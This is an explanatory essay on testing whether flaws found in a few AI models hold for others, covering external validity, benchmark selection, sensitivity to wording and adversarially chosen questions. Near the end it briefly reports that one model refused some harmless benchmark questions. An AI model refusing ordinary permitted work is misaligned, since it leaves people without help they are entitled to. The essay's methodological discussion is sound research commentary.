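# Testing whether a flaw found in a few AI models and tasks holds for others

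## What it means for a model flaw to be general

A flaw in an AI model is a repeatable unwanted behaviour, such as a systematic error, a bias or a harmful tendency. Researchers usually find a flaw by testing a few models on a few tasks. One experiment rarely settles whether the flaw also occurs in other models, on other tasks or in later versions. Social scientists call this a question of external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions of the original study.

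A familiar example of a model flaw is a chatbot miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". The chatbot is a neural network, which has a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Its architecture is the network's layers and how they connect, which the developer designs before training. The developer first trains the network on broad data, mostly text, to produce a pre-trained model that people can reuse or adapt for many tasks. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as good answers to users' questions. The starting parameters and the order of the training examples are random, but a number called the seed fixes them, so two seeds give two versions of one model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "training recipe" for everything the developer controls, from architecture and data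 to seeds, and "model family" for models that share central parts of their recipe. To test letter counting on more than one word, a researcher can build a benchmark by writing several hundred such questions and fixing a scoring rule.

### Four claims from one experiment

Suppose a researcher runs such a benchmark on one chatbot and it gets many of the answers wrong. The write-up could then make any of these claims:

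1. This model fails on these questions, asked in this way.
2. These named models fail at counting letters.
3. Models of this kind fail at counting letters.
4. Models fail at counting letters because of a named feature of their design.

Only the first is close to what the researcher observed, and even that requires repeating the test, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychologists who experiment on language models, recommends narrow wording for such results: "Under this exact wording, manipulation X affects output Y."

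A researcher who wants to claim that a flaw affects letter counting in general, and not just these questions, has to try other words and phrasings. Claiming that several models share the flaw requires testing each of them. Researchers rarely check whether a result survives rewording, according to *From Prompts to Constructs*, and a finding in GPT-4 does not automatically carry over to LLaMA or Claude, which differ in architecture and training.

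A claim about a kind of model covers models that weren't tested, so it needs evidence from at least two training runs. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish conclusions about an artifact, the one trained copy that a researcher happened to download, from conclusions about the procedure that produced it, which consists of the architecture, the training data, the scheme for setting starting parameters and the loss function (the quantity that training reduces). They trained 25 copies of BERT, a widely studied Google language model, so that other researchers could tell whether a finding applied to one copy or to the procedure. All 25 copies came from the same procedure, so a claim about chatbots in general would need evidence from several model families, sizes and developers.

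Testing a claim about a cause requires an experiment that changes the suspected feature and leaves the rest alone. Errors in letter counting are often blamed on tokenization. Language models process text in tokens, chunks often longer than a letter, so "strawberry" reaches the network as a few pieces rather than ten letters. But *CharBench* (2025) found that counting accuracy was much more closely related to how many times the letter occurs in the word than to how the word splits into tokens. This doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause, because comparing words within models that use tokens can't show what would happen without them. *SubTokenTest* (2026) provides part of that missing comparison, reporting that newer designs that work on patches of bytes instead of fixed tokens still struggle with letter-level tasks. But it also cites work in which randomly varying the split improved models'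 handling of letters. Tokenization probably contributes to the errors but isn't the whole cause.

A better-studied case is the "reversal curse". A model that has learned that Alice's husband is Bob often fails to answer correctly when asked who Bob's wife is. Many researchers took this for an inherent limit of autoregressive models, which generate text by predicting each token from the ones before it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture and training objective and changed only the data, adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom. A pre-trained model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned on the enlarged data, answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without the additions.

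They also proved that a one-layer network trained on forward facts alone gives the right answer to a reversed question exactly the same score as a wrong name from the same list, so it can do no better than guess among the names. With the added sentences, the right answer gets a higher score. The proof makes simplifying assumptions (the network weighs both parts of the question equally, and "wife of" is the exact mathematical opposite of "husband of"), so it explains how the trick can work but does not guarantee that it will work in a large model.

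So the autoregressive design alone was not the cause. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared other training objectives on four reversal benchmarks and found that reversal worked only when training made the model predict the source entity, Alice in this example. That fits the trick with the added sentences, since "The name of Alice is Alice" ends with the model predicting "Alice". The paper also found little sign that the successful models stored one fact they could use in both directions. They seemed instead to store two separate entries, one for each direction. A fix can therefore raise the score without producing the understanding that people take the score to measure.

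### The undefined population

A claim about a kind of model requires a way to tell which models belong to that kind. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examines this difficulty for research on the internal workings of language models, but it applies equally to research on flaws. Trott defines a model instance as a system with a particular architecture, initial set of parameters and training dataset. Changing any of the three gives a different instance. The same model trained from two random seeds therefore counts as two instances. So, on a natural reading, do a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned descendant, because the descendant has been trained on more data. Trott allows that other dimensions, such as the prompt, could extend the definition.

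Researchers test a few language models to learn about a larger population of them. A pollster can draw names at random from a register of voters, but there is no register of language models, and it isn't obvious what one should include. It might list every model on sale today or every model that someone could build with present methods, and it might give more weight to the models with the most users. Trott asks what a representative sample of language models would be and finds no clear principles for answering. Testing whatever models are available doesn't help much, because developers release models for their own research or commercial reasons, not to cover the range of possible designs. Trott compares this problem to one in cognitive science, which for a long time drew conclusions about human thought from samples with too many English speakers from Western industrialised countries.

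Researchers can describe single models instead of making claims about a population of models. That is reasonable for a hospital that uses one system and wants to know whether it is safe, but it doesn't help anyone choosing among systems or writing rules for all of them. Researchers can also name a small population and limit their claims to it, as Trott did in an experiment on attention heads (components of the network) in four sizes of one model family.

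In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models from six companies two questionnaires from human psychology and treated the models as a population of subjects. On average, the models rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive than people do. The researchers warn that the models are not independent draws because they share training data and methods, so they report how far the models agree and how each one shifts from its own starting point. Agreement among eight related models may be much weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent ones. To find out where the negative answers come from, the researchers also compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, and found that the earlier version gave more positive answers. The abstract presents this result, from a single pair of models,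 as a finding about "base models".

### Four types of validity and the treatment effect

König and colleagues provide more exact terms for these gaps. They borrow four types of validity from the social sciences and use them to judge three low-cost research strategies. A team might, for example, fine-tune a model on customer-service chats and find that it then makes more arithmetic mistakes.

- Statistical validity concerns whether the measured difference is reliable, given that the team used a limited number of questions and training runs.
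- Internal validity concerns whether the chats caused the mistakes. Something else may have changed at the same time. König and colleagues give the example of new architectures that seem to outperform old ones, when developers have also been tuning their training data towards the benchmarks.
- External validity concerns whether the effect also appears under the training recipe that the reader cares about, for instance that of a much larger model.
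- Construct validity concerns whether the treatment and the measurement match the question. Privacy researchers, for example, often fine-tune a model on some private text several times over and then test how much of it leaks. In pre-training a model typically sees a text once and often forgets it, so these tests tend to overstate the leakage.

The central quantity is the recipe-specific treatment effect. Write ψ for a training recipe, a for the treatment (a change to that recipe) and y for the outcome. Then y(a) is the outcome with the treatment, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and the effect is

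τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ].

E is the expected value, meaning the average over the random variation that remains when the recipe is fixed. In the imaginary case, let y be the share of arithmetic questions the model gets wrong. If y averages 30% with the customer-service chats and 10% without them, the effect is 20 percentage points.

Now take a second recipe, ψ′, perhaps from another company. Suppose its model gets 12% wrong with the chats and 10% without, an effect of 2 points. External validity is about the gap between the two effects,

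τ(a, y; ψ) − τ(a, y; ψ′),

which here is 18 points. For König and colleagues the result from one recipe is externally valid for the other only if the gap is zero. That is a strict standard. A reader who only wants to know whether the chats do any harm could settle for two effects in the same direction, and would get them here, though 2 points might well be noise.

Pooling the recipes does not solve the problem, because the average of the two effects, 11 points, describes neither model. In the general form, the average is taken over a distribution of recipes, Π, and someone has to decide which recipes to include and how to weight them. This is the same problem of an unspecified population that Trott raises.

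Two adjustments make the formula easier to use for flaws. First, some flaws aren't the effect of a treatment. When chatbots miscount letters, for example, researchers can compare the error rate, E[y | ψ], across recipes. Second, ψ covers how developers make a model but not how people question it afterwards. In the scheme of König and colleagues, new wording or a new task changes the outcome y, which brings it closer to construct validity, while *From Prompts to Constructs* counts prompts and tasks under external validity, along with model families and versions. König and colleagues concede that the line between the two types can be blurry. The wider usage of external validity is more practical for flaws, since users will vary their wording.

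### Two opposite errors

Overgeneralising a flaw means treating a failure found in a few models or tasks as one that all of them share. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited more than 18,000 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the models tested (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). A language model classified the abstracts, and the researchers corrected the estimate using 231 papers they had coded themselves. The figure covers reports of success as well as failure. To illustrate the problem, they describe an imaginary clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract reads "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical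 diagnosis", and a doctor reasonably concludes that such systems are useless for diagnosis. Gringras and Salahshoor add that they don't know whether a stronger model would have passed.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives an example of a flaw being treated as more general than it was. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that small additions to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, could fool the best systems of the day. One system's score fell from 81 to 39. Later papers cited the result as a fact about "current deep learning systems", although by 2019 a newer model, XLNet, fell only from 89 to 69 on the same test. Bowman argues that a field that believes such claims works on problems it no longer has and prepares badly for systems that work well. A company that can see its system working will also ignore researchers who call it incapable, and will then ignore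 them when they correctly report that it does harm. Bowman therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was deliberately designed to trick that model or one like it.

Readers can also make the opposite error of dismissing a general flaw as a quirk of one model. In the SQuAD figures, XLNet still lost 20 points. A reader who ignored the 2017 finding because its models were obsolete would have missed a weakness that had shrunk by only about half.

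*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading chatbots could correctly count the Rs in "strawberry", and that there were signs developers had trained them on this question. But ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes on slight variations, in which the word was misspelled with an extra R and the question included a distracting parenthesis. These few hand-picked examples show that the letter-counting flaw persisted, but not how common it was. Anyone who retested only the original question would have wrongly concluded that the flaw was fixed.

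The mistake is harmless with strawberries but more serious with the race and gender biases that Bowman describes in typical applied language systems. He saw no reason to expect larger models to resolve these biases satisfactorily. An employer who blames a CV screener's bias on one faulty model and switches to another with the same bias will keep rejecting the same applicants.

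## How studies choose the models and tasks they test

Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models comes from a handful of models, which they often picked for practical reasons. Surveys of published papers show that the choice has been narrow.

### What the surveys find

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers from before August 2025 on how well Transformer language models handle syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences. Transformers are the architecture behind most current language models. The papers contain 3,074 results, of which 30% are for BERT alone and 58% are for BERT and its variants. These percentages count results, so a paper with many tests weighs more than a paper with one.

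BERT also differs in type from the models behind chatbots. It is bidirectional, meaning that it predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. Chatbots run on autoregressive, or causal, models, which use only the preceding words. Of the studies in the review, 59% tested only bidirectional models and 28% tested only causal ones. Causal models have dominated the more recent papers, but only 13% of the studies compared the two types, so there is little direct evidence on whether a weakness of BERT also occurs in chatbots. The type seems to matter, since bidirectional models tended to score higher on BLiMP, a benchmark that checks whether a model rates a grammatical sentence as more likely than an ungrammatical one.

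The choice of tasks is just as lopsided. Most of the studies test formal features such as subject-verb agreement or parts of speech, which researchers can easily check with existing tools, especially in English. Far fewer test rules where syntax and meaning interact, such as the rule that "ever" usually needs a negative word or a question nearby, and models generally do worse on these. They also do worse in languages with few digital resources. Graichen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 1,557 accuracy scores covering 113 languages and found that accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a five-level scale of digital support. Since researchers have concentrated on English and on easier constructions, the literature probably makes models look better at syntax than they are. The multilingual evidence is also narrower than it looks, because one study supplies 77%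 of the scores for agreement.

Researchers who work with newer models instead favour OpenAI's GPT family. In *PRISMA-LLM*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) analysed 888 papers on automating systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on a question. Most of the papers that used a large language model used one from the GPT family. The papers mostly apply models rather than look for flaws, but many report where the models fell short. Among papers that named an identifiable model, 84.1% used only proprietary or hosted systems, which run on a company's own computers, 4.9% used only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 11.0% used both kinds. Of the papers on large language models, 45% mentioned small or narrow data as a limitation, and 40% mentioned that results depended on the prompt or the settings.

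A third survey, *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers the kinds of flaw that researchers write about. From almost 250,000 papers dating from January 2022 to March 2025, the researchers identified 14,648 that discuss limitations of large language models. Reasoning was the most common subject, followed by generalisation, hallucination (made-up facts), bias and security. By early 2025, more than 30% of papers on language models discussed limitations. The researchers worked from titles and abstracts and used a language model for most of the sorting, so their counts measure attention to limitations, not how many models anyone tested. In a sample of 445 papers rated by hand, 169 mentioned a limitation only briefly, for instance to justify a new method, and nine were entirely about limitations.

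### The age of the tested models

Studies that test only a few models may also test old ones. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pre-trained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a major conference on language processing. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in autumn 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. A similar check on EMNLP, another conference held later that year, gave a median of two years.

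Ten papers make a small sample, but the gap had practical consequences. Anyone reading the literature at the time would have compared the successes of current systems with the weaknesses of earlier ones. On one version of the Winograd Schema test, where a model needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly worse than chance and the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. DeBERTa's design and programming interface were so similar to BERT's that researchers could generally have run their BERT code on it unchanged. Checking whether the results of the five BERT-only papers held for a better model would therefore have taken little extra work.

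Bowman's figures are now out of date, and the field has since moved from BERT to chatbots, but individual studies still lag. Zabaleta and Lin's study, published in September 2026, covered papers that had appeared by June 2025. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied failures that users of open-weight models had reported before 23 April 2025, so their newest evidence was at least eight months old on publication. Two examples can't show how common such delays are across the field. Careful studies take time, and a delay does no harm if the abstract names the models and the date.

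### Reasons for a narrow choice

Graichen and colleagues think BERT became so dominant because it was available early, performed well and suited many research questions. Access to the model's internals matters too. Many of the syntax papers use probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier on the values inside a network to see whether, for example, a certain layer holds information about parts of speech. Researchers can probe a model they can download, but usually not a hosted chatbot. Those who need only a model's answers can use a hosted chatbot without buying hardware, which probably helps explain why GPT is popular among the papers on systematic reviews.

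Time and money also limit the number of tests. In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods for correcting the errors of trained image classifiers. One method took 323 hours on a single dataset. For ImageNet, the largest dataset, they used a ready-made network because training one from scratch was too expensive. They also dropped 19 of the 36 methods they found in the literature because they could not reproduce or adapt them. Tests in robotics cost even more. In *VoxelSBFL*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) predicted the failures of AI-controlled robot arms entirely in simulation, because they had no suitable robot and repeating thousands of movements on a real one would have cost too much.

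Researchers also want to compare their results with earlier ones. Bowman notes that people doing analysis often have an incentive to stay with older models, so that they can be sure of reproducing effects others have seen. This is sensible for following up a particular effect, but running more tests on BERT doesn't show whether a result holds for other models. Peer reviewers may also encourage this by asking for results on familiar datasets, although researchers who care about comparability would probably choose those datasets anyway.

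Findings about closed models are also harder to check. Zabaleta and Lin point out that a hosted system's behaviour may change after a paper is published. A researcher who repeats the test and gets a different answer can't easily tell whether the original finding was wrong or the company has altered the model. If the company withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the test at all. Zabaleta and Lin therefore ask authors to report the exact version and the date they used it, which helps readers interpret the result but doesn't make the old model available again. A downloaded model stays the same, which is a good reason to prefer one for research that others should be able to check, even if far more people use the hosted ones.

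### Choosing datasets after seeing the results

Researchers can make all these choices in good faith before a study begins. They can also make them afterwards, when they know which datasets give the result they were hoping for. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, worked out how much difference this could make. They took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, which used 18 datasets, and varied four of its choices:

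- the datasets, using either all 18 or one of eight subsets, such as those with fewer patients (nine options)
- the measure of performance (two options)
- the way of filling in scores when a method failed to produce one (four options)
- the way of combining scores across datasets, such as the mean or the median (four options)

That gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 ways to analyse the same experiment. Eight of the 13 methods ranked first in at least one of them, and ten ranked last or tied for last in at least one. Even a method that ignores everything about the individual patient ranked as high as third.

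No honest researcher would try all 288 analyses, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher with a favourite method who adjusts one choice at a time, keeping whichever option ranks that method highest. For eight of the 13 methods, this reached the method's best rank in any of the 288 analyses. Eleven methods needed no more than two adjustments. The choices of datasets and performance measure generally made the most difference.

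The example is about ranking prediction methods, but someone testing neural networks for a flaw has the same freedom. A researcher who wants to show that chatbots can't count letters could leave out the words they get right, or report only the stricter of two scoring rules. Nobody knows how often researchers do this. Nießl and colleagues conjecture that researchers often make such choices after seeing the results, and add that a reader of the finished paper can't check. They also note that the number of datasets in a comparison usually depends on what is available or affordable, not on a calculation of how many the question requires.

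### How researchers defend their choices

Many software engineering papers include a "threats to validity" section, where authors list reasons their results might be wrong or might not apply elsewhere. These sections are useful because authors have to explain what they chose and why. The explanations vary in quality, as the three studies of repairs, robots and user-reported failures show.

A study by You and colleagues lists its choice of datasets as a threat to external validity. They respond that they followed earlier work in using five popular datasets and models, which allows consistent evaluation and extensive comparison. This is a good reason for the design, because earlier researchers had tested one repair method only on handwritten digits and another only on small pictures of objects, so nobody could tell which was better. Running all the methods on the same five datasets also showed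 that some of them don't carry over well from one dataset to another. Of the 80 combinations of method and dataset, 17 either didn't work at all or made the model's accuracy more than 10% worse. But consistent testing provides no evidence about models that weren't tested, so the response doesn't address the threat.

The customary selection causes another problem, because each dataset comes with its own network:

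| Dataset | Images | Classes | Network | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | LeNet5 | 8 |
| UTKFace | faces | 2 | FaceNet | 11 |
| CIFAR10 | objects | 10 | VGG16 | 42 |
| CIFAR10S | objects, some without colour | 10 | ResNet18 | 69 |
| ImageNet | objects | 1,000 | DenseNet121 | 249 |

A repair method called Apricot corrected over 70% of the errors on MNIST but only 2.62% on CIFAR10S, and on ImageNet it did more harm than good. From this and similar results, You et al. conclude that current methods work better on small models. But the images changed along with the network, so the methods may do worse because the networks are larger, the images are harder, or both. Separating these explanations would require testing a small and a large network on the same dataset.

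Kanwal and colleagues state their limits more directly. They tested four vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on two simulated tasks, and they say the findings may not hold for other models, tasks or environments. They also tested whether their method carries over from one task to another. The method divides the space around the robot into small cubes and maps which ones the arm tends to pass through in failed attempts. They built these maps from attempts to pick up an object, then used them without retraining to predict failures in moving one object near another.

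Kanwal and colleagues measured the method's performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failed attempt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average over the four models fell from 0.704 on the original task to 0.572 on the new one. SpatialVLA's score fell from 0.732 to 0.511, while EO1's fell only from 0.665 to 0.618. On the new task, a simpler measure based on how unsteadily the arm accelerates averaged higher, at 0.617. They conclude that anyone reusing a map should first check it on the new task, and their evidence supports that.

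Their defence of simulation is weaker. They cite the simulator's developers, who reported a strong correlation between robots' performance in the simulator and in reality. But the method depends on where failures happen, and a simulator could get the success rate right even if the failures happen in different places.

Yu and colleagues generalize furthest beyond their data. They classified 705 failures that users of three open-weight model families, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They acknowledge that they had no reports about closed models such as GPT-4, but argue that many of their findings should apply to those models too. One reason they give is that many failures are closely tied to basic architectures, including the Transformer, that the leading closed models also use.

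Their own results contradict this. In all three families, most failures came from the software environment or from users' settings (74% for Llama, 73% for Qwen and 58% for DeepSeek). Only 50 of the 705 failures came from bugs in the core algorithm. In the main part of the paper, they conclude that the problems come from the shared software around the models and not from particular architectures. If so, a shared architecture is a poor reason to expect the same failures elsewhere. Also, 61.1% of the failures were crashes, which aren't flaws in a model's behaviour.

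Their other reason fits the data better. Companies with closed models use much of the same software, such as PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks, so their engineers may run into some of the same incompatibilities. This wouldn't apply to the companies' customers, who reach the model over the internet and install none of that software. It may not apply fully to the engineers either, because a company that controls its own machines can stick to one combination of software versions that works. Even the open families differed clearly. Llama users reported four times as many crashes as wrong or garbled outputs, while DeepSeek users reported the two almost equally often. Qwen users filed 449 of the 705 reports, so the overall percentages mostly describe their experience.

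## What changes when the questions, wording or task change

Decades before anyone tested a chatbot, psychologists worked out why a result from one set of questions can seem much more general than it is.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1964 the psychologist Coleman imagined two experimenters studying a word task such as spelling. One believes people do better on nouns than on verbs, and the other believes the opposite, but there is actually no difference. The first experimenter picks, say, 20 nouns and 20 verbs at random, and by chance the nouns are a little easier to spell. She tests a large group of people on these 40 words and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. The second experimenter draws 40 other words, happens to get easier verbs, and finds a significant advantage for verbs.

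Both results would hold with different participants. If the first experimenter gave the same words to a thousand more people, she would get the same answer with greater confidence. Her mistake is to draw a conclusion about all nouns and verbs from statistics that cover only the 40 words on her list. Statisticians call a factor fixed if the conclusions cover only the cases tested, and random if those cases stand for a wider population. She analysed words as a fixed factor when her question required a random one. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973.

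Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, argue that people who test language models easily commit the same fallacy. They gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, lists that repeated two words in random order, such as "mango" and "peach", and asked how many times the first word appeared. Then they changed details that ought to make no difference. One version used "airedale" and "aspidistra" instead of the fruits. Another made mangoes about 70% of the list instead of about half. A third kept the fruits but put the list before the question instead of after it. GPT-4 answered 500 newly generated lists in each condition, with these percentages correct:

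| Items in list | Original | Other words | 70% mangoes | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 70.2 | 96.6 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 88.6 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 43.6 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 17.6 | 21.0 |

For lists of 20 items, GPT-4 counted correctly about half the time with the original version, less than a third of the time with the other words, and three quarters of the time with the other wording. A researcher who tested only one version would therefore report a result that depended heavily on which one they happened to use. Chance in drawing the lists can't explain such gaps. Even for 10 items, where the two wordings gave 445 and 483 correct answers out of 500, a difference that large would have a probability of about six in a million if the wording had no effect. A simple correction wouldn't work either, because extra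 mangoes made the task harder for lists of up to 20 items and easier for longer ones.

The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy q, measured on N questions, is

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/N).

For 48.2% on 500 lists this comes to 4.4 percentage points, which suggests a true value between about 44% and 53%. The results with other words and with the other wording both fall far outside that range. The formula is correct, but it allows only for the luck of which lists came up. Now let σ² be the variance in GPT-4's accuracy across all the wordings that a researcher could reasonably have chosen. The margin for a claim about counting in general, and not just about one wording, is then roughly

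1.96 × √(σ² + q(1 − q)/N).

Testing more lists shrinks the second term but not the first. A researcher who tries only one wording can't estimate σ and in effect treats it as zero, so the usual margin of error is only a lower bound. The two wordings in the table differ by 28 points, which gives a very rough estimate of 20 points for σ and a margin of about 39 points, even with a million lists. Two wordings are far too few for a reliable estimate. Ball and colleagues suggest generating many by computer. Mixed-effects models, a statistical method explained in a later section, can account for wordings, words and models together.

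The same change can also improve accuracy on one task and reduce it on another. When Ball and colleagues attached a person's name to each of 21 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median rose from 36% to 66%, while its accuracy at sorting the list fell from 88% to 15%. This would be strange in a person, because people usually find a median by sorting first. GPT-4's accuracy at multiplying a four-digit number and a two-digit number also depended on their order, at 80% in one order and 69% in the other.

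These scores are out of date, because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4. The researchers also didn't ask GPT-4 to reason step by step, and they concede that counting and sorting may be especially hard for Transformers, since every item in the list matters. They found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 and in small Mistral and Llama models, but those are from the same period. The argument doesn't depend on the scores, though, because nobody can know that a change of wording is harmless without trying it, and experience with people is a poor guide to which changes will affect a model's answers.

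### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

A score can also change because of scoring errors. One common automatic method compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, such as "A" and "B", and counts the most probable one as the answer, without checking any written answer. Another method searches the response for text in a fixed format. If a new wording leads the model to use a synonym or a different layout, either method may mark a correct answer as wrong.

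Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether this accounts for the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies had reported. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the content. Four were open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were hosted models from OpenAI and Google. Wherever an automatic scoring method existed, they scored the answers twice, once with that method and once with another language model, the "judge", which was given the question, the correct answer and the response.

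On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the automatic method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. The paper also reports a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which is impossible for twelve scores with that standard deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit. The judge also made the ranking of models more consistent across templates. For the four open-weight models, the average correlation between the rankings from two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

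In the study's mathematics benchmark, the automatic scorer recognises different ways of writing the same expression, and both methods gave a correlation of about 0.96. This is good evidence that poor scoring, not the models, produced much of the reported sensitivity.

Some of it remains, however. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using the judge raised the correlation for the four open-weight models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for this benchmark, but that includes the three hosted models, which are probably easier to tell apart from the small ones. They also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, each asked in all 12 templates. The verdict was the same across all templates for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal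 impact on correctness. That is reasonable for the average score, where gains and losses can cancel out, but for someone who asks a question once, the template may still determine whether the answer is correct.

Faulty scoring also does not explain the results of Ball and colleagues, because if a list contains seven mangoes, a count of six is wrong under any scoring rule.

This remedy has a weakness, because the judge is also a language model and may be sensitive to wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that research on judges has paid little attention to how people phrase their instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers gave two judges the same 10 questions 20 times under each of two equivalent instructions, and the majority verdict changed for several questions, though 10 questions is a very small sample. Hua and colleagues, however, repeated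 part of their study with a second judge and got nearly identical scores. Their judges also had an easy task, because they were given the correct answers.

*JudgeSense* (2026) reports that an AI judge can agree well with people on average and still change its verdict on individual items when someone rewords the instruction. Its verdicts may also change when the instruction stays the same, so researchers have to measure this noise separately before they attribute changes to the wording. This applies to any study of rewording, even one that doesn't use a judge.

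A model that is stable under one kind of change may not be stable under another. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares language models with human survey respondents. On questions about values, people gave the same answer to different phrasings about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models always did. That perfect consistency is a defect for a company that wants to simulate a survey, because real respondents vary more. The order of the answer options still affected some models. When researchers reversed the options in a question about attention to politics, the share choosing a particular answer fell by 4.4 percentage points among people, 0.3 for OpenAI's model and 10.6 for Mistral's. Anyone who reports that a model is "sensitive to prompts" therefore needs to specify what was changed.

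### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Researchers sometimes build a test by having people write questions while a model answers them, and keeping the ones it gets wrong. Bowman argues that a score on such an adversarially collected test is almost no evidence of how capable a model is. Suppose a model answers 99% of all possible questions correctly. Anyone with enough patience can collect 500 questions from the remaining 1%, and the model will score zero on them. Models that closely resemble it will also do badly, however capable they are. On questions that call for judgement, where careful people often disagree with the majority, one could even build a test on which a careful person scores zero.

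These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, and Bowman treats using them to compare models as a separate matter. Problems arise when later papers cite the scores without mentioning how the questions were chosen. One of Bowman's examples is a paper that cited results from such a test to claim that language models ignore negation.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark built with a milder form of this selection. Its questions are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A question qualified if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd in such a capable model. The researchers then wrote variants of each question, changing the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture but not the logic, and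 kept only variants that some model also got wrong at least once. They removed ambiguous questions and those that fewer than three out of four people solved, which left 136 families of four questions, 544 in all.

They put each question to 18 models six times. The single-try score is simply the share of correct answers. The consistency score is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions in a family four times. If it answered a question correctly c times out of six, the probability that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

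C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The consistency score for a family multiplies this value across its four questions. For a question with five correct answers out of six, the value is 5/15, or one third. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 tries at a family therefore has a single-try score of 96% for that family but a consistency score of only 33%. The averages, in per cent, were:

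| Model | Single try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7 | 76.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5 | 68.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7 | 67.6 |
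| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 56.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8 | 44.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 |

Part of the gap between the columns arises because more tries give a model more chances to fail. On average, about half of the shortfall from 100% consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions that it got wrong on only some of them. Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% for consistency if it hadn't refused some of these harmless questions.

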